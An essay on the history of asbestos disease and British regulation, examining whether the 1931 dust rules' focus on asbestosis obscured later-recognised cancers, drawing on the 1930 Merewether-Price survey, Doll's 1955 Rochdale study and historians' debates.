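# Asbestosis, mesothelioma and the harms that early dust limits did not consider

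## Asbestos, its diseases and the difference between risk and ignorance

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of natural mineral fibres that are strong and resist heat. The three main commercial kinds are chrysotile (white asbestos), amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) lists every form as a cause of cancer. Chrysotile is the only form still mined commercially, according to *About Asbestos*, a page by IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency.

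The asbestos industry dates from 1879, when chrysotile mining began at Thetford in Canada. Within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred asbestos products. *Asbestos*, a chapter by David Gee and Morris Greenberg in a 2001 collection of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to control, covers the history from then to the bans of the late 1990s. Gee had advised a trade union on health and safety, and Greenberg was a medical inspector of factories who helped set up Britain's first mesothelioma register. Builders and engineers wanted asbestos for boiler and pipe insulation, roofing, water pipes, gaskets, brake linings and fire blankets, and some of these uses saved lives. According to a 1919 estimate, theatre fires killed 2,216 people during the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos insulation would have prevented 95 per cent of these deaths, though Gee and Greenberg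 report this only as a claim.

Miners were the first to breathe asbestos dust, followed by the factory workers who spun and wove the fibre. Installers were often at greater risk than either group, and insulation workers were at greater risk than people in manufacturing. A fibre large enough to see, about as thick as a human hair, is a bundle of some two million finer fibrils, which abrasion releases. Cutting, drilling or stripping the material can therefore release dust decades after it was installed. *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites a study that attributed about 46 per cent of mesotheliomas among British men born in the 1940s to building work, including 17 per cent to carpentry alone.

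Exposure also reached people who never handled asbestos for a living. Living with an asbestos worker or near an asbestos factory is a well-documented risk. One London surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, he had used hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation. Only about a third of mesothelioma cases among British women in the 2000s came from their own work or from living with an exposed worker. The Health and Safety Executive takes the rest as a sign of background exposure, much of it probably from buildings.

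Asbestos dust causes several diseases, three of which matter most here. The comparison below combines figures from Gee and Greenberg with those in *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026), a companion report from the same regulator.

| Disease | Tissue affected | Typical exposure | Latency (first exposure to disease) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Lung tissue, which scars | Heavy, usually for ten years or more | Usually several decades; shorter in very dusty work |
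| Lung cancer | Lung | Usually ten years or more; smoking multiplies the risk | About 20 to 25 years |
| Mesothelioma | Lining of the chest, less often of the abdomen | Sometimes only months | Typically at least 30 years; about 40 on average |

These figures are rough. The first reported case of lung disease from asbestos dust was a man of 33 who had worked with it for only fourteen years, most of them in a very dusty room, so "several decades" describes later, cleaner workplaces better than early ones. Duration is also a poor measure of dose, since a few months in thick dust can put more fibre into the lungs than years in thin dust. Still, the contrast between asbestosis and mesothelioma is large. Mesothelioma is almost always fatal, and it killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024.

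The risk also depends on the type of fibre. *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* cites a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) that compared deaths from lung cancer and mesothelioma. Among workers exposed to crocidolite, or blue asbestos, there were 160 excess lung cancers and 341 mesotheliomas. For amosite (brown) the numbers were 137 and 44, and for chrysotile (white) there were more than 500 excess lung cancers and 55 mesotheliomas. At a given exposure, the risk of mesothelioma is much higher for blue and brown asbestos than for white, while the difference for lung cancer is less extreme. Two factories with identical dust counts could therefore have quite different patterns of disease if they used different fibres.

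Long latency also makes it very hard to show either that current exposure is dangerous or that it is safe, a problem Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". If a factory halves its dust, nobody can observe the effect on cancer for another twenty to forty years. By then the factory has probably cut its dust again, so the managers can truthfully say that the sick worked under the old conditions.

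### Thresholds and the critical effect

A threshold is a dose below which an exposure causes no harm. The critical effect is the harm a regulator uses to calculate an exposure limit. Ideally, it is the harm that appears at the lowest dose, because a limit that prevents that harm will also prevent the others. But the regulator can only choose from harms that have already been identified.

Suppose asbestosis takes 50 units of dust over a working life, and the regulator sets a limit with a safety margin that keeps everyone below 40. If a second disease takes 80 units, the limit prevents it too, even though nobody has heard of it. If the second disease takes only 5, every worker who accumulates between 5 and 40 units is in danger even though the employer complies with the law. A limit based on one harm is certain to protect against another only if the other takes at least as much dust. If it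 takes less, protection depends on how much margin the regulator happened to leave.

If a disease has no threshold, any exposure limit above zero leaves some risk. Gee and Greenberg report that by 1986 IARC had found all three commercial kinds of asbestos carcinogenic, with no known safe level of exposure. Without a known safe level, regulators have no basis for claiming that a limit above zero gives complete protection, even though a safe level may exist.

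Dust limits usually refer to a concentration in air, in fibres per millilitre (f/ml), but a worker's dose depends on that concentration multiplied by the time exposed. Someone who works for six months at 2 f/ml gets a hundredth of the dose of someone who works at that level for fifty years. The smaller dose seems negligible for asbestosis but may not be for mesothelioma. Britain's limit in the late 1960s was 2 f/ml, and the people who set it did not consider lung cancer or mesothelioma.

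An asbestosis limit still gives some protection against cancer. The same dust causes all three diseases, so less dust means fewer cases of each. Gee and Greenberg argue that firmer action on asbestosis before anyone discovered the cancers would at least have reduced their toll. This counts against the view that concern with asbestosis did harm, because some of the later deaths came from too little action on the known disease.

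### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws general conclusions from the 2001 case studies, distinguishes three states of knowledge. Risk means that we know the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities. Uncertainty means that we know the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Ignorance means that we do not know some of the outcomes. A safety factor, such as setting the limit at a tenth of the lowest harmful dose, can help with uncertainty, but it helps with ignorance only by luck, as in the example of the second disease above.

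A table in the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* lists mesothelioma before 1959 as a case of ignorance and asbestos disease from 1965 onwards as a case of risk. The history is less clear-cut than these dates suggest. Gee and Greenberg mention that doctors in the 1940s and 1950s had observed mesotheliomas in people exposed to asbestos, before the South African work established the link. They also say that much about the relation between dose and disease was still unclear when they wrote. If so, asbestos in 1965 arguably belonged under uncertainty, because people knew what harm it could cause but not how often.

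The European Environment Agency calls ignorance institutional when the relevant information exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people making the decision, and societal when nobody has it. In its account of MTBE, a petrol additive, the ignorance was institutional, because specialists in engines and air pollution dominated the appraisal and disregarded available information that the chemical persists in groundwater and taints it. Ignorance of the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer was probably societal until chemists proposed a mechanism in 1974. Better communication can reduce institutional ignorance, while for societal ignorance the agency recommends research, and a diversity of technologies to limit the damage from any one surprise.

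A third possible cause of delay is that decision-makers ignore warnings, which is not a form of ignorance. The same chapter lists asbestos among the cases in which they effectively did so, for short-term economic and political reasons. The three causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, while a British Factory Department inquiry in 1917 had found too little evidence to justify further action. This was institutional ignorance if the British officials had no access to what the insurers knew, but not if they had access and set it aside. Only records of who knew what, and when, can show which it was.

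The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has studied a problem closely related to societal ignorance. He argues that scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, and that this is unreliable when nobody has thought of the true theory. He calls the missing rivals unconceived alternatives, and he supports the argument with past cases in which scientists failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day would have supported about as well as the ones they accepted. The same reasoning applies to diseases. A doctor who checks asbestos workers for scarring and tuberculosis, and finds neither, has ruled out two harms, but can conclude that the work is safe only if there are no other harms to check for.

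Operational experience is the usual way to complete such a list. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. This leaves some hazards unknown, which is why he treats introducing such a technology as an experiment on society. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental in this sense. Nuclear power is a mixed case. After fifty years it is no longer experimental in some respects, but experience with waste that needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years has barely begun. Asbestos seems to be a similar case. By 1930 manufacturers had half a century of experience with it, which was plenty for learning about fire resistance and enough for learning about asbestosis. It was very little for learning about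 a cancer with an average latency of forty years, especially as far fewer people had worked with asbestos in the early decades.

Van de Poel relates this to David Collingridge's control dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unclear, but hard to change once they are clear. The longer the latency of a disease, the more time a material has to become entrenched before the first cases appear.

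### Three versions of the masking claim

The masking claim is that attention to asbestosis delayed recognition of the cancers or made people falsely confident about them. It has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and evidence for a weak version gives little support to a stronger one.

The weakest version of the claim is that asbestosis was recognised before the cancers, and the dates are enough to show this. Doctors had identified asbestosis by the time the British government issued dust regulations in 1931, and knowledge of the cancers followed. The European Environment Agency finds a similar order for benzene, ionising radiation and sulphur dioxide, whose obvious short-term effects preceded less obvious long-term ones, sometimes by many decades. But latency alone could produce this order. If a cancer took forty years to appear, a worker who started in 1900 would fall ill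 around 1940, however hard doctors were looking. The order is therefore compatible with asbestosis having had no influence on the search for cancer.

A stronger version of the claim is that asbestosis drew measurement and research away from other harms. Because this is a causal claim, it needs evidence that researchers, instruments or medical records that could have revealed the cancers sooner were devoted to asbestosis instead. The agency comes close to making this claim when it writes that clinicians' preoccupation with immediate, acute effects shaped the standards for asbestos, while the study of long-term effects lagged. But "acute" is an odd word for a disease that takes years to develop, and the passage gives no example of diverted work. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a 2013 chapter by Gee, reports a strong bias in the environmental sciences towards well-known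 problems. This makes diversion more plausible but doesn't show that it happened with asbestos.

Two other findings would count against the idea that attention to asbestosis diverted effort from other asbestos diseases. The first is that there may have been no effort to divert, since the agency finds no systematic monitoring of asbestos workers' health between 1898 and the 1920s. The second is that attention to asbestosis may have helped reveal other diseases. Autopsies of people with asbestosis found lung cancers, and by 1949 the Chief Inspector of Factories was reporting a high rate of them. Anyone arguing for diversion has to show that it outweighed such discoveries.

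The strongest version of the claim is that controlling asbestosis led people to believe asbestos was safe. Supporting it would require statements from the time in which people with some influence gave the control of asbestosis as a reason for discounting other harms, and decisions that rested on those statements. Much of the familiar evidence fails this test. The agency traces a long line of assurances back to 1906, when Montague Murray, the doctor who had seen that first patient, told a government inquiry that precautions against dust had made the disease "not so likely to occur as heretofore". He was too hopeful about the disease he knew, but his false confidence has no bearing on a harm he had never thought of. A study presented in New York in 1964 comes closer, since it raised the possibility that a factory in Rochdale had completely eliminated its specific hazards to life, but by then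 lung cancer was a known hazard of the work.

A manufacturer has reason to call its product safe whether or not anyone in the firm believes it, so its public reassurances are weak evidence of what people there believed. Private letters and minutes would be better evidence, as would decisions that exposed the people making them to the dust.

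## The 1930 asbestosis survey and the 1931 dust regulations

The British government first surveyed asbestos workers in 1928, thirty years after the first official warning about the dust. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the particles as sharp and jagged under a microscope and reported that breathing them had proved harmful. A patient who died in 1900 had told his doctor, Montague Murray, that ten people were working in the carding room when he started and that only he was still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906, but Gee and Greenberg point out that nobody tried to check it. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector named Auribault reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

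Nellie Kershaw worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, part of Turner & Newall, the leading British asbestos firm. Her doctor, Walter Joss, diagnosed asbestos poisoning in 1922. When she died two years later, the pathologist William Cooke told the inquest that asbestos particles had scarred her lungs and killed her. Joss said he saw ten to twelve such cases a year. If he was right, he knew of far more cases than the Factory Department, which at the start of 1928 had heard of two deaths in the whole country. The department seems to have been ignorant of the problem, but that only partly excuses it, because Murray had given his evidence to a government committee.

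The historian Peter Bartrip thinks lists of early warnings about asbestos make the warnings look more prominent than they were. In *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998), he notes that asbestos took up less than six lines of the Chief Inspector's 536-page report for 1899, and that the main British books on occupational disease hardly mentioned it. In his view, the evidence became compelling only in the late 1920s. In February 1928, a Glasgow hospital was treating an asbestos worker with badly scarred lungs and no tuberculosis to explain the scarring. The Home Office asked Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, to find out whether this was a coincidence. Charles Price, an engineering inspector, later joined him to study ways of controlling the dust.

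### The survey

In *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, Merewether and Price (1930) estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. They left out the many others who breathed asbestos mixed with other dusts because they wanted to establish what asbestos did by itself.

Merewether examined 374 workers. He recorded every job they had held since leaving school, their illnesses since childhood, any gassing during the war and any tuberculosis in the family. He took care not to ask leading questions about breathlessness. He then examined each worker's chest, using the average condition of industrial workers outside the dusty trades as his standard for normal. He had only 133 of them X-rayed because some factories were too far from suitable equipment.

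He found scarring in 105 people. He excluded ten of them, and an eleventh person with early signs, because earlier work such as quarrying or coal mining might have caused the damage. That left 95 cases among 363 workers, or 26 per cent. Another 21 had early signs of the disease, but he did not count them as cases.

| Years employed | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
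| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26 |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32 |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54 |
| 20 and over | 21 | 17 | 81 |

Later writers disagree about the last row. Gee and Greenberg give 66 per cent for people with twenty years or more, while David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health at Boston University, gives 80 per cent. The original count is 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent. The lower figure may come from a separate table for spinners and others in less dusty work, where four of the six people with twenty years' service had asbestosis, but that is a guess.

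The overall figure of 26 per cent overstates the rate for the industry, because Merewether had deliberately picked workers with long service. Of 775 people doing this kind of work in several factories, 62 per cent had been there for less than five years and only 17 people for twenty or more. After correcting for this, Merewether and Price put the general rate at rather less than one in eight, and the rate among people with at least five years' service at rather less than one in three.

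No such correction was possible for workers who had left, since all but one of those examined were at work on the day. Suppose 100 people start in a carding room and after twenty years 40 of them have asbestosis, 30 of whom have left because they were too breathless to work. If all the healthy ones stay, a visiting doctor finds 10 ill workers among 70 and reports a rate of 14 per cent instead of the true 40. Merewether and Price knew about the problem. They had heard of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints, and they explained that tracing such people would mean searching sanatorium records and death certificates. The rates in the table are therefore probably too low, though they would be too high if healthy workers left faster than sick ones.

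This design was much worse for detecting cancer. A person with asbestosis could often go on working for years, and Merewether and Price thought the disablement "surprisingly slight" for much of that time. Mesothelioma usually kills within about a year of appearing, so a survey of people still at work would rarely find a case. Few people had worked with asbestos long enough to develop it, since the industry had begun its great expansion less than thirty years earlier. Merewether could hardly have found mesothelioma in 1929 even if he had been looking for it, so we need not suppose that he missed it because asbestosis distracted him.

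There is a better case that silicosis was a distraction. Silicosis is lung scarring caused by free silica, the dust of quartz and similar rock, and doctors had studied it closely. Merewether and Price wrote that one reason asbestosis had gone unrecognised for so long was that research on dust had concentrated on free silica. Asbestos contains silica only in chemical combination with metals, and industries with that sort of dust had seemed free of the problem. Merewether and Price were saying at the time that attention to one known hazard had held back work on another, which is the kind of evidence the masking claim needs. But the neglected disease was asbestosis, so this doesn't show that asbestosis later drew attention away from cancer.

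People with silicosis are unusually prone to tuberculosis, so Merewether checked whether asbestos workers were too, and found no marked susceptibility. The survey's summary of findings does not mention cancer.

### The dust datum

Merewether and Price also took about 50 dust samples at the height of the workers' mouths. They expressed the results relative to spinning and similar work, which they set at 1. Weaving dry cloth without exhaust ventilation came to nearly 2, opening and shovelling raw fibre to 2.34, and filling sacks by hand in a settling chamber to 6.84. The last figure was too low because the particles had clumped together.

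Asbestosis was more common in the dustier jobs. Among people with ten to fourteen years' service, about half of those in these jobs had the disease, compared with two of the 30 in the spinning group. Merewether and Price inferred that asbestosis has a threshold, a minimum quantity of dust needed to cause widespread scarring, and that workers take longer to reach it in thinner dust. They concluded that factories would have to reduce dust below the level then found in spinning to stop the disease from developing fully within an average working lifetime. They expected a great reduction in cases within about a decade and, once dust control was perfected, "the almost total disappearance of the disease".

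Part of this aim was to delay disability. If scarring takes fifty years to disable someone instead of fifteen, most workers will have retired or died of something else first, and for asbestosis that is a real success. Delay helps much less with mesothelioma, which a few months' exposure can cause.

The law let the Home Secretary impose only what was "reasonably practicable", and the Home Office negotiated its rules with employers. Six factory inspectors met seven representatives of the asbestos firms in July 1930, and a sub-committee of two inspectors and three manufacturers then worked out the details. The sub-committee chose flyer spinning, in which a rotating arm twists the yarn, as its "dust datum". This meant spinning without exhaust ventilation but under good general conditions. Any dustier process needed preventive measures.

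Merewether and Price's figures give some reason to doubt that this protected workers even from asbestosis. In the spinning group, four of the 11 people with fifteen to nineteen years' service had the disease, as did four of the six with twenty or more. These groups were tiny, and spinners had also breathed dust from neighbouring machines and sometimes from earlier jobs. But Merewether had asked for cleaner air than he found in the spinning rooms, and the datum let one kind of spinning continue without exhaust ventilation. In July 1931 a delegation from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, asked for the rules to cover every textile process, including flyer spinning. Duncan Wilson, the Deputy Chief Inspector, refused because he thought the extension was unnecessary and certain to provoke the employers.

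The resulting Asbestos Industry Regulations took effect in March 1932, with some sections deferred for up to a year. The UK Supreme Court's *McDonald v National Grid Electricity Transmission Plc* (2014), a judgment in a mesothelioma case, reproduces the list of processes. The rules applied to:

- crushing, opening, grinding, mixing and sieving asbestos
- all stages of making asbestos textiles
- making insulation slabs, and making or repairing insulating mattresses
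- sawing, grinding and polishing asbestos articles dry, in the course of making them
- cleaning the chambers and equipment that collected the dust

Anyone mixing asbestos by hand had to do it under a mechanical exhaust draught. Mixing and some other processes were exempt if the work was only occasional and nobody did it for more than eight hours a week.

The British datum was a kind of work, but in 1938 the US Public Health Service proposed a numerical limit. After surveying asbestos textile workers in North Carolina, it suggested a tentative limit of five million particles per cubic foot of air. The limit was meant to prevent new cases of asbestosis, which was the critical effect in both countries. Five million particles per cubic foot is about 177 per millilitre, but the count included dust of every shape, so it does not convert directly into fibres per millilitre.

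### Medical examinations and the people left out

A separate scheme of 1931 provided annual medical examinations and compensation. The government extended its existing medical boards for silicosis to cover asbestos. A board could suspend a worker whose lungs made it dangerous to continue working, and the worker then qualified for compensation. If a board certified that a worker had died of asbestosis, the worker's dependants could claim a benefit.

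Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the Workers*, used Turner & Newall papers disclosed in American litigation to study how this worked in practice. People who had left the industry before May 1931 got nothing. Those who left later had to claim within three years, although the disease could take much longer to appear. The examinations covered only people in "scheduled areas", the parts of a factory used for the main manufacturing processes. At Turner Brothers in Rochdale, they covered about 500 people, half the workforce.

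The boards were also slow to suspend anyone. Between 1932 and 1940 they carried out 10,142 routine examinations, about one in ten with an X-ray, and suspended 139 people for asbestosis, 35 of whom had applied to be examined. Official figures for 1931 to 1940 show 148 deaths from the disease. The suspensions and deaths are not strictly comparable, since some of those who died had left the industry before the scheme began. The boards were also judging whether it was dangerous for a person to carry on working, rather than whether the person had asbestosis. Still, some individual cases are hard to defend. Florence Fairbourn, a weaver at another Turner & Newall factory, received a dozen "no action" certificates between 1932 and 1945 and died in 1946, aged 36, of heart disease and asbestosis.

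A former chief medical officer of the company told Tweedale and Hansen that the examinations had given workers "a false sense of security". Merewether and Price had worried that respirators would have the same effect. In both cases, the false confidence was about asbestosis, the disease the measures were meant to control.

The largest group left out were the people who used asbestos products. Merewether and Price knew that contractors were insulating boilers, pipes and ships with asbestos, and that they did much of this work on board ship. Wilson rejected the TUC's request for compulsory exhaust ventilation in ship reconditioning as impractical, and the rules left out work on board ship. Whether the rules covered laggers (workers who insulate pipes and boilers) in buildings on land remained in dispute for decades. In a 1967 report, the Factory Inspectorate took the view that they did not.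 In *McDonald*, Lord Kerr rejected the argument that the rules applied only to the asbestos industry, as the Court of Appeal had in 2001. One reason was that an exemption for occasional work would make little sense in a factory whose whole business was asbestos. But a lagger's protection in the 1950s depended on how inspectors read the rules, and the 1967 report suggests that they read them narrowly.

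The medical scheme also left out packers and warehouse staff. According to Tweedale and Hansen, Merewether found in 1932 that they were at risk and recommended that the scheme include them. Before meeting the Home Office, the manufacturers met separately "to arrange an organised line of resistance". They succeeded, but had to promise to interpret the scheme broadly. According to Hansard (1934), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary told MPs that the 1932 inquiry had revealed no need to extend the regulations. He may have meant only the ventilation rules and not the medical scheme, in which case both accounts could be true. Even so, MPs would not have learned from his answer that his medical inspector had found packers to be at risk.

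### Enforcement and results

Gee and Greenberg describe the regulations as only partially enforced and cite a count of two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. However, in Hansard (1974) a minister reported that two firms had been prosecuted under the 1931 rules between 1964 and 1970, on four charges, with fines totalling £220. He added that there were no records of earlier cases. If the two counts refer to the same prosecutions, the count of two may cover only the period since 1964, and the number before then is unknown.

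Inspectors won 120 prosecutions by the end of 1975 under the regulations that replaced the 1931 rules in 1970, according to Hansard (1976). This suggests that they had become much readier to prosecute, though the new regulations may also have been easier to break. The low number of prosecutions under the 1931 rules could mean that firms obeyed them or that nobody checked. Merewether believed that firms obeyed them, and in 1942 he wrote to the chairman of Turner & Newall praising the whole industry's efforts. In the 1970s, however, the Parliamentary Ombudsman strongly criticised the inspectors over enforcement at Acre Mill, an asbestos factory in Yorkshire, but that report covered only one factory.

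When MPs asked about deaths, ministers usually blamed exposure before the regulations. In 1934 the Home Secretary said that his department knew of about 60 deaths and that its Senior Medical Inspector attributed all of them to such exposure. He gave a similar answer about a young man in London the following year (Hansard, 1935). In 1939 a minister reported 39 deaths since 1931 among people who had worked at a single factory in Barking, and blamed the old conditions for all but one (Hansard, 1939). These answers were probably accurate, but Merewether and Price had found that even in thick dust the scarring took seven to nine years to develop fully, so the deaths reported in 1934 could not show whether the two-year-old rules worked.

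Bartrip concludes that asbestosis deaths fell relative to the size of the industry between 1931 and 1957. The Factory Inspectorate recorded 18 deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while the tonnage of asbestos that Britain imported for its own use had grown more than sevenfold. But the people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed their dust long before, when the industry was smaller, so dividing their number by the 1957 tonnage makes the rules look more effective than they were. A fairer comparison would use the number of people exposed in the 1930s and early 1940s, and it might still show an improvement, but a smaller one.

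### Were the critics judging by hindsight?

Bartrip's main opponents are the legal scholar Nick Wikeley, who has asked whether the regulations were a "licence to kill", and Morris Greenberg, Gee's co-author. According to Bartrip, Greenberg asks why the inspectors took so long to act, and Wikeley argues that manufacturers conceded only the minimum and that the TUC faced a fait accompli. Tweedale and Hansen add the evidence about the medical boards and the packers.

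Bartrip replies that the Home Office moved quickly once it had good evidence, and that people at the time were satisfied. His strongest evidence is the opinion of Thomas Legge, the TUC's medical adviser. Legge had resigned from the Factory Inspectorate because the government would not ban lead paint, so he was not inclined to accept half-measures, yet he thought the asbestos rules were a great advance that might almost eliminate the disease. In *Rejoinder*, part of a later exchange with Greenberg and Wikeley, Bartrip concedes that the rules covered too few people and processes and allowed too much dust. But he says that this became apparent only in the 1960s, and that nobody in the 1930s was suggesting that light and brief exposure could be dangerous.

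This is a good defence for mesothelioma, since nothing in the 1930 survey pointed to it. It is weaker for asbestosis, because several of the critics' complaints were made at the time. In 1931, before the rules were final, the TUC objected to leaving out flyer spinning. In 1932 Merewether recommended extending the rules to packers. In 1934 an MP named Thorne told the Home Secretary that warehouse workers had been neglected and had died as a result. Legge wrote, in a book published after his death, that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed", though he too was writing in hindsight. None of these people knew about mesothelioma, but they were asking for better protection against asbestosis, which everyone involved already accepted as real, and some of what they asked for was practicable.

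### Would stricter control have prevented the cancers?

The main objection to the masking claim is that stricter control of asbestosis would also have prevented some cancers that nobody had considered. Bartrip quotes the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who found in 1955 that asbestosis and the lung cancer associated with it had both become less common as men spent fewer years working in pre-1933 conditions. The regulations seem to have reduced lung cancer even though they did not address cancer. Doll's result was provisional, since few people had yet worked for twenty years entirely under the new rules, but it supports the objection.

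The neglect of insulation workers also supports the objection. Gee and Greenberg describe a 1964 study by the American doctor Irving Selikoff, in which 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure had asbestosis. Anyone who had looked for asbestosis wherever it occurred would have found it in these workers, and controlling their dust would have prevented some mesotheliomas as well. The authorities left them unprotected by doing too little about a disease they already knew of, so it would be odd to blame the neglect on too much attention to that disease.

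Ozonoff argues that asbestosis killed workers in the early factories before a slower disease could appear, and that as dust levels fell, workers lived long enough to develop lung cancer. The same should hold even more strongly for mesothelioma. Merewether and Price reported that heavy exposure could kill in about thirteen years, so a worker could die of asbestosis decades before a cancer would have appeared. Better control of asbestosis could therefore have raised the number of cancers for a time while still lengthening lives. It would also have made the cancers easier to notice rather than masking them. However, Ozonoff gives no survival figures, so the size of this effect is unclear.

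It is harder to say how far regulators would have cut the dust. Suppose that 1,000 workers each inhale 100 units of dust over their careers, that asbestosis develops only at 50 units or more, and that each unit carries a one in 1,000 chance of mesothelioma. About 100 of the workers will get the cancer. Cutting everyone's dose to 40 units would eliminate asbestosis and prevent 60 of the mesotheliomas, but a regulator looking only at asbestosis figures would have no reason to cut the dust further and prevent the other 40. If the workforce then grew to 7,000 at the same dose, there would be about 280 mesotheliomas, more than at the start, and still no asbestosis. These numbers are invented, but British asbestos imports did grow about sevenfold between 1931 and 1957. Blaming the regulations for such an increase in mesothelioma would require showing that they encouraged the growth, which none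 of these historians tries to do.

Percy McDonald, whose case reached the Supreme Court, was exposed at the low end of the range. Between 1954 and 1959 he visited Battersea power station to collect ash, at first about twice a month and later less often, and he sometimes wandered into areas where laggers were working. The trial judge found that his exposure was no greater than levels that people in the 1950s and 1960s thought unlikely to pose any real risk. He died of mesothelioma in 2014. Exhaust ventilation for the laggers' mixing might have helped him, but a dust limit designed to prevent asbestosis might still have allowed the small amount he breathed.

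Replacing blue asbestos with white would also have prevented many mesotheliomas, even at the same dust level. But Merewether and Price compared the three commercial kinds of asbestos and found no evidence that any of them was more likely to cause scarring than the others. Legge likewise thought that no form was comparatively harmless. Even a strict inspector in 1931 therefore had no grounds for asking a factory to make the change if he cared only about asbestosis.

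## Lung cancer in asbestos workers, 1935 to 1965

Doctors found lung cancer in asbestos workers because they were already examining them for asbestosis. In 1932 Ronald Tage, a freelance investigator, told the TUC about three people from the Cape Asbestos factory in Barking who had both asbestosis and cancer. Legge was unimpressed and, according to Gee and Greenberg, wrote that the TUC could be "quit of" Tage for a small fee. In 1935 Kenneth Lynch and Atmar Smith in the United States and the pathologist Roodhouse Gloyne in Britain published reports in medical journals.

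A few cases of lung cancer in people with asbestosis are weak evidence of a link, because asbestos workers can get lung cancer for the same reasons as anyone else. But lung cancer was still fairly rare in the 1930s, which made coincidence a less convincing explanation. The German authorities were the first to accept the link. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* lists three German papers and one Austrian review from 1938 that connected asbestosis with lung cancer. The researchers Nordmann and Sorge thought that about 12 per cent of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer. They also produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile. In 1943 the German government began compensating asbestos workers for lung cancer if they also had asbestosis, however slight.

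*Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* (Cureton, 1948) describes three recent reviews that reached different conclusions. In 1943 Wedler thought the number of lung cancers was significantly high, while Homburger, who looked at 19 known cases that year, found no reliable answer. Ernest and Nina Kennaway left the question open in 1947. Cureton blamed the uncertainty on the small number of asbestos workers and the shortage of published autopsies. He could add only one more case, a woman of 37 admitted to hospital in Newcastle in August 1945 after four months of coughing blood and losing weight.

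Kennaway and Kennaway report in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung* that asbestosis killed only 75 people in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944, while silicosis killed 2,699.

Better figures appeared in 1949, in the Chief Inspector of Factories' report for 1947. Merewether, who had carried out the 1930 survey, had compared cancers in people with asbestosis and people with silicosis. According to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995), 13.2 per cent of those with asbestosis had cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 1.32 per cent of those with silicosis.

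Silicosis was a good comparison because doctors had examined both groups for scarred lungs and were about equally likely to notice a tumour in either. Age is unlikely to explain the difference. In the Kennaways' figures, people who died of silicosis had worked for an average of 34 years, compared with 15 for those who died of asbestosis, so the silicosis group was probably older and should have had more lung cancer, not a tenth as much. By 1949, the British government had published strong evidence that asbestos caused cancer.

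### Doll's study of Rochdale

Turner Brothers had looked for lung cancer at Rochdale too. Gee and Greenberg mention three in-house investigations that found no evidence of it among asbestos workers, though the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The European Environment Agency warns against mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm", and an investigator who doesn't know how many deaths to expect can easily make that mistake.

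In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll to study the question. *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (Doll, 1955) followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in parts of the factory where they might breathe asbestos dust. Doll used the death rates of the whole male population to calculate how many deaths to expect. For example, if 2 per cent of men of a certain age die each year, one death a year would be expected among 50 men of that age. Adding these figures for all the men and years gives the group's expected number of deaths.

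Doll expected 15.4 deaths among the men and found 39. Eleven were from lung cancer, when he expected 0.8. The rest of the excess came from other lung diseases and heart disease in men with asbestosis. Gee and Greenberg describe the risk of lung cancer as ten times normal, presumably as a round figure, since 11 divided by 0.8 is nearly 14. With so few deaths, the true ratio could easily have been anywhere between about 7 and 25, but even 7 is far too high to attribute to chance.

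Doll's study was open to survivor bias because it left out anyone who had died or stopped working before completing 20 years. This could distort the result in either direction. The men who remained had breathed dust for much longer than the average employee, so their risk was probably higher. But they may also have been unusually resistant to the dust, since asbestosis had already killed or disabled some of the others. The figures therefore describe the risk to long-serving men, and we cannot use them to estimate a new employee's chance of eventually getting lung cancer.

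Looking only at current employees makes survivor bias much worse. Schepers, a South African government doctor, visited Quebec in 1949. He found that two asbestos company doctors there, who were responsible only for people still at work, knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 workers. They thought their asbestos did not cause cancer. A lawyer for the mining companies was separately collecting cases among retired men.

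### A complication of asbestosis

All eleven of Doll's lung cancer cases also had asbestosis, as did the patients in the earlier reports. Doctors tended to regard the cancer as a complication of asbestosis, arising when lung tissue scarred by the dust became cancerous. On this view, a worker without asbestosis had no added risk of lung cancer.

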